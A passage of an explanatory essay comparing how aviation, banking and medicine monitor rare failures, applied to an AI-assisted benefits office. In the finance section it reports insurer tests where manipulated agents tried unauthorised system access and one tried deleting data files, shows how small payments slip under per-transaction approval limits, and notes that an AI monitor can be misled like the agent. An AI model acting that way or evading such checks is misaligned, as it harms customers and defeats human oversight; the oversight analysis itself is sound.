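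Deaths vary even more from year to year. According to the Flight Safety Foundation, the fatal accident rate fell from 0.27 to 0.11 per million departures in 2025, but deaths rose from 296 to 387. The crash of an Air India flight leaving Ahmedabad accounted for 260 of those deaths.

Accident rates don't help estimate the risk of a kind of accident that hasn't happened yet. After n independent trials without a failure, the 95% upper bound on the probability of failure per trial is the value of p for which (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05. When n is large, this bound is about 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. Statisticians call this approximation the rule of three.

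An office that has decided 1,000 claims without a grave failure can therefore be confident only that its risk is below 0.3% per claim, which is 30 times the one in 10,000 assumed earlier. To be equally confident that the risk is below one in 10,000, it would need to decide 30,000 claims without a grave failure. If its risk were exactly one in 10,000, it would have only a 5% chance of doing so.

To show an accident rate of one in a billion flight hours, the rule requires three billion hours without an accident. ICAO's *Report of the Thirty-First Meeting* (2026), from its safety monitoring group for Asia and the Pacific, puts traffic in the airspace with 1,000-foot separation at about 15 million flight hours in 2025. At that level of traffic, the region would need about 200 years without an accident to show such a rate. Aviation therefore relies on precursors, events that can lead to accidents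 but happen far more often.

### Exceedances, confidential reports and alert levels

In flight data monitoring, an airline downloads the data its aircraft record on every flight and uses software to search them for exceedances, such as an approach that was too fast or too steep. ICAO requires such a programme for aeroplanes above 27 tonnes. Suppose an airline makes 10,000 landings a month and 2% of its approaches are too fast. That is 200 events a month, enough for the airline to notice a rise to 3% within a month, although it might fly for decades without a crash.

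Recorders show what an aircraft did but often not why, so aviation also depends on people admitting mistakes. Since 1976, NASA has run a confidential reporting system for the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the American regulator. Pilots, controllers and mechanics send reports to NASA, which has no power to punish them and removes their names. If someone reports an unintentional violation within ten days, the FAA generally waives the penalty, though not for accidents or crimes. NASA warns that these reports can't show how common a problem is, because people choose what to report.

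Airlines and regulators turn such data into safety indicators, each with an alert level. ICAO's safety management manual has described a simple way to set these levels from the mean and standard deviation of the previous year's monthly figures. An alert follows if one month is more than three standard deviations above the mean, two months in a row are more than two above it, or three in a row are more than one above it.

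With the benefits office's 50 audits a month, that means four errors in one month, three in each of two months, or two in each of three. The rule would take about five months on average to detect a doubling of the error rate, and it would raise a false alarm about once in 32 months. The CUSUM with a limit of 3 described earlier takes about seven and a half months but raises roughly half as many false alarms. Under the aviation rule, a slow rise in errors may also never trigger an alert, because each new year's baseline includes the previous year's increase.

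Annex 19, ICAO's set of standards on safety management, requires airlines and other providers to run a system for finding hazards, assessing them and checking that the remedies work. ICAO's Council adopted a second amendment in June 2025, which applies from 26 November 2026. According to ICAO's *Amendment 2 to Annex 19* (2026), the revised text has a chapter on developing "safety intelligence". ICAO's *Safety Management* page also announces a manual on how to collect, analyse and share safety data. Countries then have to put the amendment into practice, as Tanzania's regulator, TCAA, told aviation companies in *Adoption and Implementation of ICAO Annex 19 (Safety Management)* (2026).

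### How height errors feed a collision model

Pressure altimeters become less accurate as an aircraft climbs, so in 1960 aviation authorities doubled the vertical gap between aircraft at high altitude to 2,000 feet. Rising fuel prices in the 1970s gave them a strong reason to bring back the 1,000-foot gap, which lets more aircraft fly at the heights where they burn the least fuel. ICAO's *Manual on a 300 m (1 000 ft) Vertical Separation Minimum* (2012) explains how they decided whether the smaller gap was safe.

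Experts from several countries projected worldwide accident records forward to about 2000, allowing for improvement, and assigned a share of the total to this type of collision. Their answers ranged from one to ten fatal accidents per billion flight hours. They settled on 2.5 for collisions caused by faulty height-keeping equipment. Planners for the North Atlantic, which in 1997 became the first region to use the smaller gap, added a target of five for all causes, including mistakes by pilots and controllers. A collision between two aircraft counts as two accidents.

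The collision model multiplies three quantities:

accidents per flight hour ≈ (passings per hour) × (chance of sideways overlap) × (chance of vertical overlap)

ICAO's design values are 2.5 passings an hour with an aircraft flying the opposite way at the next level, a 5.8% chance that one passes directly above the other, and a 1.7 in 100 million chance that the two have lost all 1,000 feet of vertical separation. Multiplying these gives about 2.5 per billion hours.

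Satellite navigation keeps aircraft close to the centre of their route, so those that lose their vertical separation are more likely to collide. If the sideways spread halves, the chance of sideways overlap doubles. Agencies therefore have to measure navigation again as it improves, rather than assume that more accurate instruments reduce every risk.

The third factor is the hardest to estimate. Almost no one observes a 1,000-foot altimeter error, so ICAO's limits also cover smaller ones. No more than 2 in 1,000 height errors may exceed 300 feet, and no more than 3.5 in a million may exceed 500 feet. Analysts can fit a curve to the measured errors to estimate how often very large ones occur.

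The estimated frequency of large errors depends heavily on the curve used to model them. If 2 in 1,000 errors exceed 300 feet, a bell curve predicts that fewer than one in a billion trillion exceed 950 feet. A double exponential curve, which has heavier tails, predicts about three in a billion. The agencies therefore also look for individual aircraft with large errors, and American monitors found 278 such aircraft between 2016 and 2026.

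ICAO's *Guidance Material for the Continued Safety Monitoring of the Asia-Pacific RVSM Airspace* (2026) warns that pilots, controllers and collision-avoidance systems often cannot detect altimeter errors, because they all rely on the aircraft's own reading. Monitoring agencies instead measure the aircraft's true height with ground stations or satellite positioning, and compare it with the true height of its assigned level, which they calculate from weather data.

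Human mistakes enter the estimate separately. Suppose a controller tells the next control centre to expect an aircraft at 31,000 feet, then clears it to 33,000 feet and forgets to pass this on, so the next centre protects the wrong level. Any departure of at least 300 feet from the assigned or agreed height counts as a large height deviation. The Australian Airspace Monitoring Agency's *RVSM vertical safety assessment* (2026) describes how a group of specialists reviews each report and decides how many minutes the aircraft spent at an unprotected level and how many levels it crossed. Analysts multiply these figures by the risk per minute and per level, which depends on the surrounding traffic, and divide the total by flight hours. Even an event without a collision adds to the estimated risk, in proportion to how dangerous it was.

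### When the estimate exceeds the target

In 2025 the estimated risk in the Pacific airspace monitored by PARMO, an FAA organisation, was 8.05 fatal accidents per billion flight hours, well above the target of five. Operational errors accounted for 7.96 of this, or 99%, and equipment for only 0.09, so testing only altimeters would have made the airspace look very safe.

Accident records could not have revealed the problem. At almost two million flight hours a year, a rate of 8.05 fatal accidents per billion hours means one about every 64 years, while the target would allow one about every 102 years.

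The airspace stays open when risk exceeds the target, but under ICAO's manual the regional planning group should find out why risk has risen and start remedial action. In the Pacific, one deviation that lasted 64 minutes led to a change in the air traffic control software and refresher training for controllers. If an aircraft's own height-keeping is at fault and an investigation doesn't resolve the problem, the country that approved the operator can suspend or withdraw its approval. Monitoring agencies have no such power, but if a country fails to act, they can propose that ICAO's regional group add it to a list of deficiencies.

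Remedies can take years. PARMO had also found that risk exceeded the target in 2024, when aircraft spent 880.5 minutes at incorrect levels. The estimate for the wider Pacific area was above target and rising every year from 2016 to 2019, and was still above target in 2025, at 5.67. There has been more progress between Hawaii and the American mainland, where estimated risk fell from 15.1 per billion in 2024 to 6.4 in 2025 because the total duration of reported deviations halved. The number of deviations rose from 40 to 42, so a simple count would have suggested that safety had declined slightly.

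The main weakness is that estimates of operational risk depend on what people report. ICAO lists one report of a height or position error for every 2,092 flight hours in South Korea, but one for every 46,259 hours in Southeast Asia. Several control centres, including Delhi and Hanoi, have sent months of reports with no deviations, which the monitoring agency sees as a possible sign of under-reporting. In the airspace around Australia, reports rose from 71 to 123 in a year, and the estimated risk more than doubled. The meeting recorded the rise in reports as better reporting. Reporting may have improved and risk may also have increased, but the figures can't show how much of the rise was real.

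North Korea's airspace is an extreme case. It had no reported deviations in 319 flight hours, so its estimated risk was zero, and ICAO records it as meeting the target. Even if every deviation was reported, by the rule of three, zero deviations in 319 hours is consistent with a true rate of one every 106 hours, about 20 times South Korea's rate.

### Precursors for the benefits office

The office has three obvious candidates for precursors, and each of their counts can mislead.

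| Candidate | What it might warn of | How the count can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Override | Wrong AI recommendations | The caseworker may be the one who is wrong, and overrides fall when staff stop checking |
| Reversal on appeal | Grave failures after a wrongful refusal | It comes months late and depends on who appeals |
| Near miss caught by review | Wrong decisions that reviewers miss | It rises when reviewers check more carefully |

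A reversal on appeal might be a precursor of a worse harm, but it can't be a precursor of the wrong decision, which has already happened. The office therefore has to name the harm it wants to predict and the steps that lead to it, as aviation does with its three factors.

Suppose the AI wrongly recommends stopping payments in 5 claims out of 1,000. Caseworkers miss two of those five, and one in 20 of the families affected loses its home before anyone corrects the mistake. The risk of a grave failure is then

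0.005 × 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.0001

or one in 10,000 claims. The office would have about one grave failure a year but 60 wrong recommendations to stop payments. If these doubled, a likelihood-ratio test of the kind described earlier would need about 1,500 labelled claims to detect it. Detecting a doubling of grave failures directly would take about 78,000.

This gain is real only if the other two factors stay the same or the office keeps measuring them. Aviation authorities review traffic patterns every year for this reason. At the office, the one-in-20 chance that a family loses its home after wrongly losing its payments depends on families' savings, their landlords and how fast appeals move. Staff could follow up every such family, but 24 cases a year would give only a rough estimate. If two of 48 families lost their homes over two years, the 95% interval for that chance would run from about 0.5%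 to 14%.

Multiplying average rates also assumes that the steps are unrelated. If the AI makes most of its mistakes with people who speak little English, and those people are also the least likely to appeal, the true risk is higher than the product. The office would have to estimate the risk separately for such groups.

An institution would also need to know what share of near misses its reviewers catch. It could add 50 invented files with known errors to their work and count how many they catch. If they catch 30 in January and 20 in June, a fall in recorded near misses over those months wouldn't show that errors had become less common. A random audit by someone who hasn't seen the AI's recommendation would be the equivalent of aviation's outside measurement of aircraft height.

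Finally, the precursor has to predict harm in data that the office did not use to choose it. Branches with more wrong recommendations should later have more grave failures per claim, and grave failures should fall after an update that reduces wrong recommendations. One office would wait years for enough cases, so several would have to pool their results. Until then, overrides and near misses are useful for finding faults to repair, but the office shouldn't use them to estimate how many families will lose their homes.

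### Outcomes, recorders, investigators and protection

Aviation's methods depend on institutions that took decades to build. Aviation has definitions of an accident, recorders that survive crashes, investigators independent of the airline, and protection for people who report mistakes. AI-assisted decision-making has some of these, to varying degrees.

Even aviation doesn't have a single count of outcomes. IATA, the airlines' trade association, counted 51 accidents in 2025, while ICAO counted 85. IATA's count of fatal accidents rose from seven to eight that year, but ICAO's fatal accident rate fell. Both organisations can still find nearly every airliner crash, whereas benefits offices and banks never learn whether many of their refusals were right. Hospitals usually learn that a patient has died, but not always whether a different recommendation would have prevented the death.

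Case files and logs could serve the same purpose as flight recorders if institutions kept them together, but the EU's logging rules for high-risk AI don't apply until December 2027 at the earliest.

The inspector general who examined survivors' claims at the US Department of Veterans Affairs comes close to an independent investigator, but an inspector general chooses which programmes to review. International rules require an investigation after an airliner crashes, and no comparable rule requires one after a single wrongful refusal of a claim. AVweb's *IATA Reports Lower Accident Rate, Higher Fatalities In 2025* mentions IATA's concern that delays in aviation investigations are holding back safety improvements.

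Protected reporting is probably the easiest of the four to copy. Staff at the veterans' department took their worries about an automated tool to a journalist. A public office could instead let caseworkers report their own mistakes to an ombudsman, who would remove their names and have no power to discipline them. They might still report less than pilots do, because they lose nothing when they approve a wrongful refusal, whereas a pilot who ignores a fault may die in the crash.

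Confidentiality also limits what outsiders can learn. Monitoring agencies in Asia and the Pacific remove aircraft call signs and other identifying details before they share reports more widely. When one agency suggested giving more detail to international bodies such as IATA, several countries raised legal and privacy concerns. An office that published its near misses would face the same concerns about its claimants.

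Sean McGregor modelled the AI Incident Database, a public database he founded in 2020, on aviation's collections of failures. The database relies largely on press reports that people submit and editors review. The OECD also runs a public monitor, which finds incidents in news articles automatically. Institutions can use both to learn about failures that others have already had.

AI incident databases lack the exposure counts needed to calculate a failure rate, so they can't be used to compare reporting rates at two benefits offices. ICAO's reports also have gaps, but ICAO knows the flight hours, so it can tell that South Korea files 22 times as many reports per flight hour as Southeast Asia.

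### EASA's rules for AI

The EU's AI Act leaves most of the regulation of AI in aircraft to aviation law, which must take the Act's requirements for high-risk systems into account. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) published its first proposal for doing this, NPA 2025-07, in November 2025, and describes it as a set of detailed specifications for trustworthy AI. AIN's *EASA opens first artificial intelligence consultation* (2025) says that the proposal covers AI assurance, human factors and ethics, and that the consultation would last three months. EASA planned a second proposal for 2026 to put the framework to use, according to Aviación al Día's *EASA publishes its first regulatory proposal on artificial intelligence in aviation* (2025).

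The proposal is cautious. In a statement quoted in Halldale's *Navigating the Runway*, EASA says it will at first limit how critical an AI system's task may be, and that safety-related systems must not keep learning while in use. Companies must also complete a comprehensive risk assessment before applying for authorisation.

Aviation's ban on continued learning makes monitoring easier, because a year of data then describes one model. Benefits offices often can't rely on this, since a supplier may change the underlying model without telling them. But even a fixed model can become less safe when its surroundings change, as vertical separation did when aircraft got new navigation equipment.

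EASA's 2024 concept paper on machine learning deals with this through continuous safety assessment. The company has to decide in advance which data to record and set target values, thresholds and evaluation periods. Once the system is in service, the company watches for trends that reduce the safety margin and corrects what it finds. A benefits office could put the same terms in its contract with an AI supplier and require the supplier to give notice before changing the model.

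## Comparison with finance

Each evening, banks that trade in markets estimate how much they could lose by the following evening, and a day later they can check the estimate. This gives them an advantage over both aviation and the benefits office. Regulators monitor how the estimates compare with actual losses and attach fixed consequences to the results. Lenders get feedback much more slowly, and their problems are closer to those of the benefits office.

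### Value at risk and its backtest

Value at risk is the loss that a bank expects to exceed only rarely. At the 99% level, it is the same measure as the upper tail used earlier to compare offices A and B, but for one day instead of one month. If a bank's value at risk at this level is $10 million, its trading losses should exceed $10 million on about one day in 100. Regulators call such a day an exception, and they call comparing past forecasts with results a backtest.

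The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, which sets international standards for bank capital, has banks count their exceptions over the most recent 250 trading days, or about a year. A correct model should produce 2.5 exceptions on average. The number of exceptions puts the bank in a green, yellow or red zone, and the zone determines a multiplier for the capital the bank must hold.

| Zone | Exceptions in 250 days | Chance if the model is correct | Chance if exceptions are twice as common as they should be | Capital multiplier |
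|---|---|---|---|---|
| Green | 0 to 4 | 89% | 44% | 1.5 |
| Yellow | 5 to 9 | 11% | 53% | 1.7 to 1.92 |
| Red | 10 or more | 0.02% | 3% | 2 |

A bank with a correct model leaves the green zone in about 11% of years, so over five years it has a 43% chance of doing so at least once. A bank whose exceptions are twice as common as they should be still has a 44% chance of staying in the green zone for a year. The backtest has little power because it counts events that should happen only two or three times a year. All three probabilities treat the days as independent.

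The count also does not reflect the size or timing of losses. If value at risk is $10 million, a loss of $10.1 million and a loss of $1 billion each count as one exception. Five exceptions in one week count the same as five spread over the year, although clustering suggests that the model adjusts too slowly when markets become turbulent.

A bank that leaves the green zone has to hold more capital, so more of its funding must come from shareholders, who bear its losses. Under the current Basel standard, the bank calculates its expected shortfall, the average loss in the worst 2.5% of cases, using a period of market stress. It then multiplies the average expected shortfall over the past 60 days by the figure in the table. If that average is $100 million, the bank needs $150 million in the green zone, $170 million after five exceptions and $200 million after ten. The backtest still uses value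 at risk. Some countries still apply an older rule that multiplies value at risk, instead of expected shortfall, by between 3 and 4.

The current standard also requires a backtest for each trading desk. If a desk has more than 12 exceptions in a year at the 99% level, the bank must calculate that desk's capital with the regulators' formula instead of its own model. A fault on one desk can therefore have consequences even if gains elsewhere hide it in the bank's total.

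Traders can distort the comparison by reacting to losses. If shares that a bank holds start to fall in the morning and its traders sell them at noon, the day's loss may stay below value at risk only because they sold. Similarly, a hospital's warning can look false because doctors treated the patient. Banks therefore also calculate what they would have gained or lost if they had kept the previous day's positions, and they use the method that gives more exceptions. They can do this because the shares they sold still have a market price, but a hospital has no record of what would have happened to a patient without treatment.

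### Loans and operational losses

A lender waits much longer to see the results of its decisions. Banks usually treat a borrower as in default once a payment is 90 days late, and many credit models predict whether a borrower will default within a year. A bank can't fully check such a model's predictions for January's loans until the following January. If it makes 10,000 loans a month, it will have made 120,000 with the same model by then.

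Lenders can watch for payments that are 30 days late as an early warning of default. This works only while late payments predict default as they did before. During the pandemic in 2020, many lenders let customers pause payments, so a borrower in serious difficulty might not have appeared as late.

A recession can push many borrowers into default together, so defaults are correlated, like the benefits office's errors when the payroll feed breaks. Suppose a model predicts that 200 of 10,000 borrowers will default, and 300 do. If defaults were independent, the extra 100 would show that something was wrong, but with a correlation of only 0.01 between defaults, they could just reflect a bad year. As in the mortgage study described earlier, the lender has to separate a shift that affects everyone from a failure to tell borrowers apart.

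Banks also record operational losses, which come from fraud, failed systems, human mistakes or outside events. These include losses from faulty AI recommendations. Under the Basel standard, banks use ten years of loss data and generally record losses above €20,000. The standard's capital formula includes a component equal to 15 times a bank's average yearly loss, though regulators can keep loss history from affecting the capital requirement, as the EU does.

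Rare large losses dominate these records. Suppose a bank loses $10 million in small incidents every year, plus $900 million in one incident. Its ten-year average is $100 million, which gives a loss component of $1.5 billion. Once the large incident is more than ten years old, the average drops to $10 million and the component to $150 million, although the bank may be no safer. Some banks pool their records to see more large losses, but a loss at another bank may be weak evidence about their own controls.

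A record like this would work poorly for the benefits office. Each ordinary error does $500 of harm, far below the threshold, so the office would record none of them unless it recognised that many had the same cause and grouped them. The record would also omit wrongful refusals that nobody appeals, because it would cover only the office's own losses.

### Aggregate model risk

Aggregate model risk is the risk from all of an institution's models together, including the risk from what they share and how they interact. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), known as SR 26-2, sets out how banks should manage it. The Federal Reserve and two other American regulators issued the guidance on 17 April 2026. It replaced a 2021 statement on models for detecting money laundering and SR 11-7, which had been the main American guidance on model risk since 2011 and also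 covered aggregate risk.

Under the new guidance, a bank should assess each model's risk individually and then consider the models together. The combined assessment should cover interactions between models, shared data, assumptions and methods, and anything else that could affect several models at once.

Suppose a bank has ten models, each with a 5% chance of a serious failure in a given year. The bank should expect an average of half a failure a year, whether or not the failures are related. If the models fail independently, the chance that five or more fail in the same year is about one in 16,000. If all ten use the same income data and fail only together, when that data is wrong, the chance is 5%. Testing each model separately would not show which case applies.

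The bank can find such dependencies with a model inventory, a register of the models it uses or is developing. The regulators say an inventory should hold enough information to manage risk for individual models and in aggregate. In the example, the inventory would need to list each model's data source, so that staff who found a fault in the income data could look up all ten models that use it.

The Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* also covers two checks on a model's performance. In outcomes analysis, a bank compares the model's outputs with what later happened, as in a value-at-risk backtest. In ongoing monitoring, it checks whether the model still works as customers, products and markets change. Large or persistent errors may lead the bank to adjust the model or build a new one. Under the guidance, banks should also monitor models they buy, even if the supplier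 does not share its code or data.

A bank decides how closely to monitor a model largely by the model's materiality, which combines its purpose with the size of the business it affects. This saves effort, but the bank could miss a risk that many small models share. Two hundred models that each handle a small portfolio might all seem immaterial, yet a fault in their shared data could do great damage. The bank would notice this risk only if it kept the small models in its inventory and assessed them together.

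The guidance has no formula for calculating aggregate model risk and sets no limit on it, whereas a fifth exception in the backtest has a known consequence. The guidance is also non-binding. Supervisors will not criticise a bank merely for departing from it, though they can act if poor management of model risk leads to unsafe practices or breaks the law. The regulators expect it to be most relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in assets.

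Their definition of a model excludes simple arithmetic and fixed rules with no statistical, economic or financial theory behind them. Robodebt's income averaging was simple arithmetic, so a bank that used a similar formula might not have to include it in its model inventory.

### The exclusion of generative AI and agents

SR 26-2 doesn't cover generative AI, which produces text and other content, or AI agents, because regulators consider these systems "novel and rapidly evolving". It does cover other kinds of AI. Banks should use their general risk management to decide what controls the excluded systems need. The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), a bulletin from the regulator of America's national banks, announced plans to request information on how banks use AI, including generative AI and agents.

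There is a good case against excluding generative AI. A system that changes quickly needs more monitoring because last year's test results may no longer apply. The principles in SR 26-2 are also broad and non-binding, so including generative AI would not have tied banks to a particular method. A bank could keep an inventory of its chatbots and check what data they share without waiting for chatbot-specific rules.

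The regulators' position is still understandable. Outcomes analysis works best when a prediction can be compared with a clear result, such as whether a borrower repaid. But a summary of a loan file can be good or bad in many ways. Guidance written for credit scores could lead banks to run tests that are easy to apply to generative AI but reveal little about it.

The exclusion is hardest to defend where the two kinds of system work together. Suppose a language model reads payslips and passes the income to a conventional credit model. SR 26-2 covers the credit model, including the quality of its inputs, but not the language model that produced them. A bank that followed this boundary closely might discover that the income figures were wrong but have no one responsible for finding out why.

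### The Financial Stability Board's 12 practices

The Financial Stability Board (FSB), which coordinates national financial authorities, completed guidance on 15 October 2026 that covers both generative AI and agents. According to DIGIT's *12 Steps to Safer AI Adoption in Financial Services* (2026), the FSB recommends 12 voluntary practices, four for governance across a firm and eight for managing AI systems from the initial risk assessment onwards. Firms can adapt the practices to their size and to the risk of each use.

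Under the final practices, firms should test and assess AI systems regularly. The FSB's June consultation draft, *Sound Practices for Responsible Adoption of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026), explained what this involves. Where possible, firms should set thresholds for acceptable performance before they see the results. They should check accuracy, how well a system works in new conditions, and whether it gives the same answer to the same question on different days. For an agent, they may also have to monitor individual actions, because an agent can reach its goal by unacceptable means.

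For cases where real outcomes are scarce, the draft suggests comparing a system's output with that of another system, preferably one that uses different data or methods. This could help a lender in the year before defaults appear. Disagreement between the two systems would show the lender which decisions to check, but both systems could be wrong even when they agree.

The draft describes a large bank that tested a new machine-learning model for its trading business. The new model didn't consistently outperform the existing one, and its training data didn't represent the data it would be used on, so the bank kept the existing model. Comparing the models before deployment prevented a problem that monitoring would otherwise have had to find.

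The FSB recommends that firms include AI risks in their existing risk framework so that they can manage risk across the firm. In the draft, a risk function separate from the business units may monitor AI risk across the organisation, and records for each use of AI can list the other models, systems and suppliers it depends on. Some large banks have central inventories with software that identifies these dependencies, while some banks that use less AI rely on spreadsheets.

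Some banks that use the same agent for several tasks have begun to track risks by agent as well as by task. This is a sensible response to common-cause errors. If one agent reads documents for the mortgage, credit card and fraud teams, a fault in that agent could appear in their separate reports as three unrelated problems.

### When an agent must ask for approval

The FSB strengthened its advice on agents after the consultation. It now advises firms to set clear, risk-based triggers for when an agent must seek human approval, according to The Express Tribune's *Global financial watchdog calls for more human oversight of agentic AI* (2026). The FSB also removed a suggestion that firms treat agents as "synthetic employees". It warns that agents don't reason as people do and may interpret their goals in unexpected ways.

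DIGIT describes tests at a large life insurer in which people could manipulate agents into trying to enter systems without permission. One agent tried to delete data files.

The June draft's examples of possible triggers include high-risk actions, steps outside the agent's original task and transactions above a certain value. A limit on single transactions is easy to understand, but it is a per-output check. An agent that needs approval for any payment above $10,000 could pay out $450,000 in one day without approval by making 500 wrong payments of $900 each.

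The firm could add a trigger for the day's total, say $50,000, which would stop the agent after 55 of these payments. It could add another for repeated payments to one customer. The draft also mentions switching to stricter oversight when performance measures deteriorate, so a firm could tie its approval rules to a running error rate.

### Regulators' doubts about human review

In its draft, the FSB recommends human oversight but recognises that a person's presence does not guarantee an effective check. Reviewers need the ability, authority and incentive to intervene. A reviewer judged only on how many files they clear has a reason to approve whatever the AI recommends, so the FSB suggests rewarding the quality of oversight decisions.

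It also suggests looking for rubber-stamping, where people repeatedly approve an agent's recommendations without changes. A high approval rate is as ambiguous as a fall in overrides at the benefits office, so the firm would have to re-examine some approved cases.

Scale is a harder problem. The Asian Banker's *Financial Stability Board points banks towards AI monitoring AI* reports the FSB's warning that an agent may take hundreds of steps towards a goal and make a mistake at any of them. Suppose an agent at the benefits office took 300 steps for each claim and a caseworker needed 20 seconds to check each step. Checking one claim would take 100 minutes, and checking the month's 1,000 claims would occupy about ten full-time staff, who could decide the claims themselves instead.

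For agents, the FSB therefore points firms towards "human in command", in which people set limits on what an agent can do alone but do not approve each decision. As the number of agents grows, it expects other AI systems to monitor them and alert people to problems. Such a monitor could check every step, but it may miss the same errors as the agent. If both use the same language model, a document that misleads the agent may also mislead the monitor. The FSB's advice to compare systems that use different data or methods would make sense here too.

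Two other safeguards in the draft don't depend on a reviewer noticing a mistake in time. A "kill switch" lets staff stop or restrict a system, and "contestability" lets customers challenge its output. Both have limits as safeguards against cumulative risk, because staff need some signal before they use the switch and customers can challenge only the decisions they know about.

### Many firms with the same model

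A bank's inventory shows what its own models share, but other banks may use the same models. In December 2025, the scientific committee of the European Systemic Risk Board, the EU body that watches for threats to the whole financial system, published a report on AI and systemic risk. The committee listed model uniformity among the features of AI that can amplify such risk. If many firms use similar models, they may take similar positions and react to bad news in the same way. The committee was also concerned about dependence on a few AI suppliers and the speed of automated trading.

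Suppose ten banks each hold $1 billion of the same bond, and each uses a model that sells a fifth of the bank's holding if the price drops by 5%. Every $1 billion of sales lowers the price by another 3%. If only one bank uses the model, it sells $200 million and lowers the price by 0.6%. If all ten use it, they sell $2 billion and lower the price by 6%, which is enough to trigger the models again. Each sale may be a reasonable way for one bank to reduce its risk, but together the sales increase the losses of all ten.

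In August 2007, before modern AI, many hedge funds that traded with quantitative models lost heavily within a few days. The usual explanation is that one or more funds sold in a hurry, and that others held many of the same shares. This shows that losses can spread among firms with similar strategies, but not how much more similar AI has made today's firms. Firms that use the same language model may still give it different data and instructions.

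A single bank cannot detect this risk by backtesting, because a year of calm markets produces few exceptions no matter how similar the banks are. Supervisors would have to collect data from many firms on the models and suppliers they use. Under the FSB's twelfth practice, firms should consider concentration among AI suppliers, but one bank can't know how its competitors' models will react.

In financial markets, one firm's sales can lower prices and lead others to sell, so individually reasonable sales can cause a crash. Benefits offices don't trade with one another, so a wrong refusal in one office doesn't spread to others this way. A shared supplier is still a danger to them, though, and a ministry would need the same kind of register as a financial supervisor to identify that danger in advance.

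### Correlation assumptions before 2008

The 2008 financial crisis is a strong argument against trusting an aggregate figure simply because a sophisticated model produced it. In the years before the crisis, banks bundled mortgages and sold claims on the payments in layers. Investors in the junior layers took the first losses, so those in the senior layer lost money only if defaults were high enough to exhaust the layers below. Rating agencies often gave the senior layer their highest grade, triple-A.

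Suppose a bundle contains 100 mortgages, each with a 5% chance of default, and the senior layer loses money only if at least 16 default. If defaults are independent, the chance of such a loss is about one in 27,000. Now suppose house prices fall across the country in one period out of 20. Each mortgage's chance of default is 24% in that period and 4% in the others, so the average is still 5%. The chance that the senior layer loses money rises to about one in 20.

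A person who checked each mortgage separately could have estimated its 5% risk correctly without knowing which of these figures applied, because the figures differed only in how closely defaults were assumed to be related. Many models before the crisis were based on the assumption that defaults were only weakly related. Recent data seemed to support this, because American house prices had not fallen sharply nationwide for decades.

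House prices then fell across the country. Moody's, one of the largest rating agencies, eventually downgraded 83% of the mortgage securities it had rated triple-A in 2006, according to the US Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission. The correlation assumptions were one cause. Many lenders had also accepted false or unchecked statements of income, and the agencies earned their fees from the firms whose securities they rated.

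An institution that reports aggregate risk should therefore publish its assumption about correlation next to the total, and show what the total would be in a bad case. Its recent records may not be enough to choose that case. If the benefits office estimated correlation from a year in which the payroll feed never broke, the estimate would have the same kind of flaw as the mortgage models. The office could instead identify which single faults would affect the most claims and calculate the harm from each, including faults that had never happened.

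### Harms that capital can't cover

Capital works because financial losses can be added together and paid for. A bank that loses $50 million on bonds and gains $30 million on shares has lost $20 million, which it can cover with money from its shareholders. If it holds enough of this capital, it survives and its depositors lose nothing.

A benefits office can set aside money for back payments in the same way, which may limit the harm from an ordinary error. But the payment often arrives after the family has borrowed at high interest or lost its home. Similarly, compensation from a hospital may not restore an injured patient's health. The reserve mainly protects the institution from running out of money, but in these cases the family or patient is in the greatest danger.

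Incentives also differ. A bank bears its own trading losses, so it would have a reason to monitor them even without a regulator. The office saves money when it wrongly refuses a claim, so someone outside it needs to impose a cost for these errors. That cost should help claimants rather than merely increase a reserve.

The office can borrow the backtest's fixed zones. At 50 audits a month, it collects 250 labels in five months and expects five errors if the true error rate is 2%. It could define up to eight errors as green, nine to 12 as yellow, and 13 or more as red. At a true error rate of 2%, the count would fall outside the green zone about 7% of the time. At 4%, it would do so 67% of the time and reach the red zone 20% of the time.

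In the yellow zone, the office would double its audits and search for a common cause. In the red zone, it would also re-examine earlier refusals of the same kind and pay any money owed, without waiting for people to appeal. It would stop using the AI if caseworkers made fewer errors without it. An outside body should set these responses in advance, so that managers can't dismiss a bad result as chance.

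## Comparison with medicine

Hospitals need to notice quickly when care becomes more dangerous, because a patient's death can't be undone, whereas a bank can replace lost money. They also need to avoid blaming staff for deaths that nobody could have prevented. A surgeon who accepts the sickest patients will lose more of them than an equally skilled colleague with healthier ones. Statisticians have developed charts that adjust for how sick patients are, and researchers have begun to apply them to medical AI.

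### Risk adjustment

An ordinary CUSUM adds the same amount to its score after every death. A risk-adjusted CUSUM adds less if the patient was already likely to die. Steiner, Cook and colleagues (2000), in *Monitoring surgical performance using risk-adjusted cumulative sum charts*, set each patient's weight with two formulas:

After a death: ln(R / (1 − p + R × p))

After a survival: ln(1 / (1 − p + R × p))

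Here p is the risk of death predicted before the operation, and R is the increase in the odds of death that the hospital wants to detect, such as 2 for a doubling. With R = 2, the weights for two patients with different predicted risks are as follows.

| Predicted risk | Weight after a death | Weight after a survival | Survivals that cancel one death |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | +0.673 | −0.020 | 34 |
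| 20% | +0.511 | −0.182 | 3 |

Suppose a surgeon operates on 100 patients with a predicted risk of 20%, and 20 of them die, as predicted. The 100 patients' weights add up to about −4.4, so the chart tends to stay near zero. If the hospital had assigned every patient a 2% risk, the weights would have added up to +11.9. Steiner and colleagues set the alarm at 4.5, so the hospital would have investigated a surgeon who was doing as well as expected.

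The test data covered 6,994 heart operations at one British centre between 1992 and 1998. A formula fitted to the first two years of data predicted each patient's risk from a score that combines age, diabetes, kidney function and other factors. Predictions ranged from 2.5% to 86%. Without adjustment for predicted risk, the trainee surgeons seemed unusually good and one experienced surgeon seemed unusually bad. Both alarms disappeared after adjustment, because the trainees had been given easier cases and the experienced surgeon harder ones.

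With the limit at 4.5, a false alarm comes about once in 9,600 patients, or every nine years at this centre. The chart takes an average of 215 patients to detect a doubling of the odds of death, compared with 485 for a chart that simply adds up deaths minus predicted deaths. At the centre's average death rate, there would be roughly ten extra deaths among those 215 patients. Nine years is an average, and Gombay, Hussein and Steiner (2011), in *Monitoring binary outcomes using risk-adjusted charts*, warn that more than half of all false alarms come sooner than the average.

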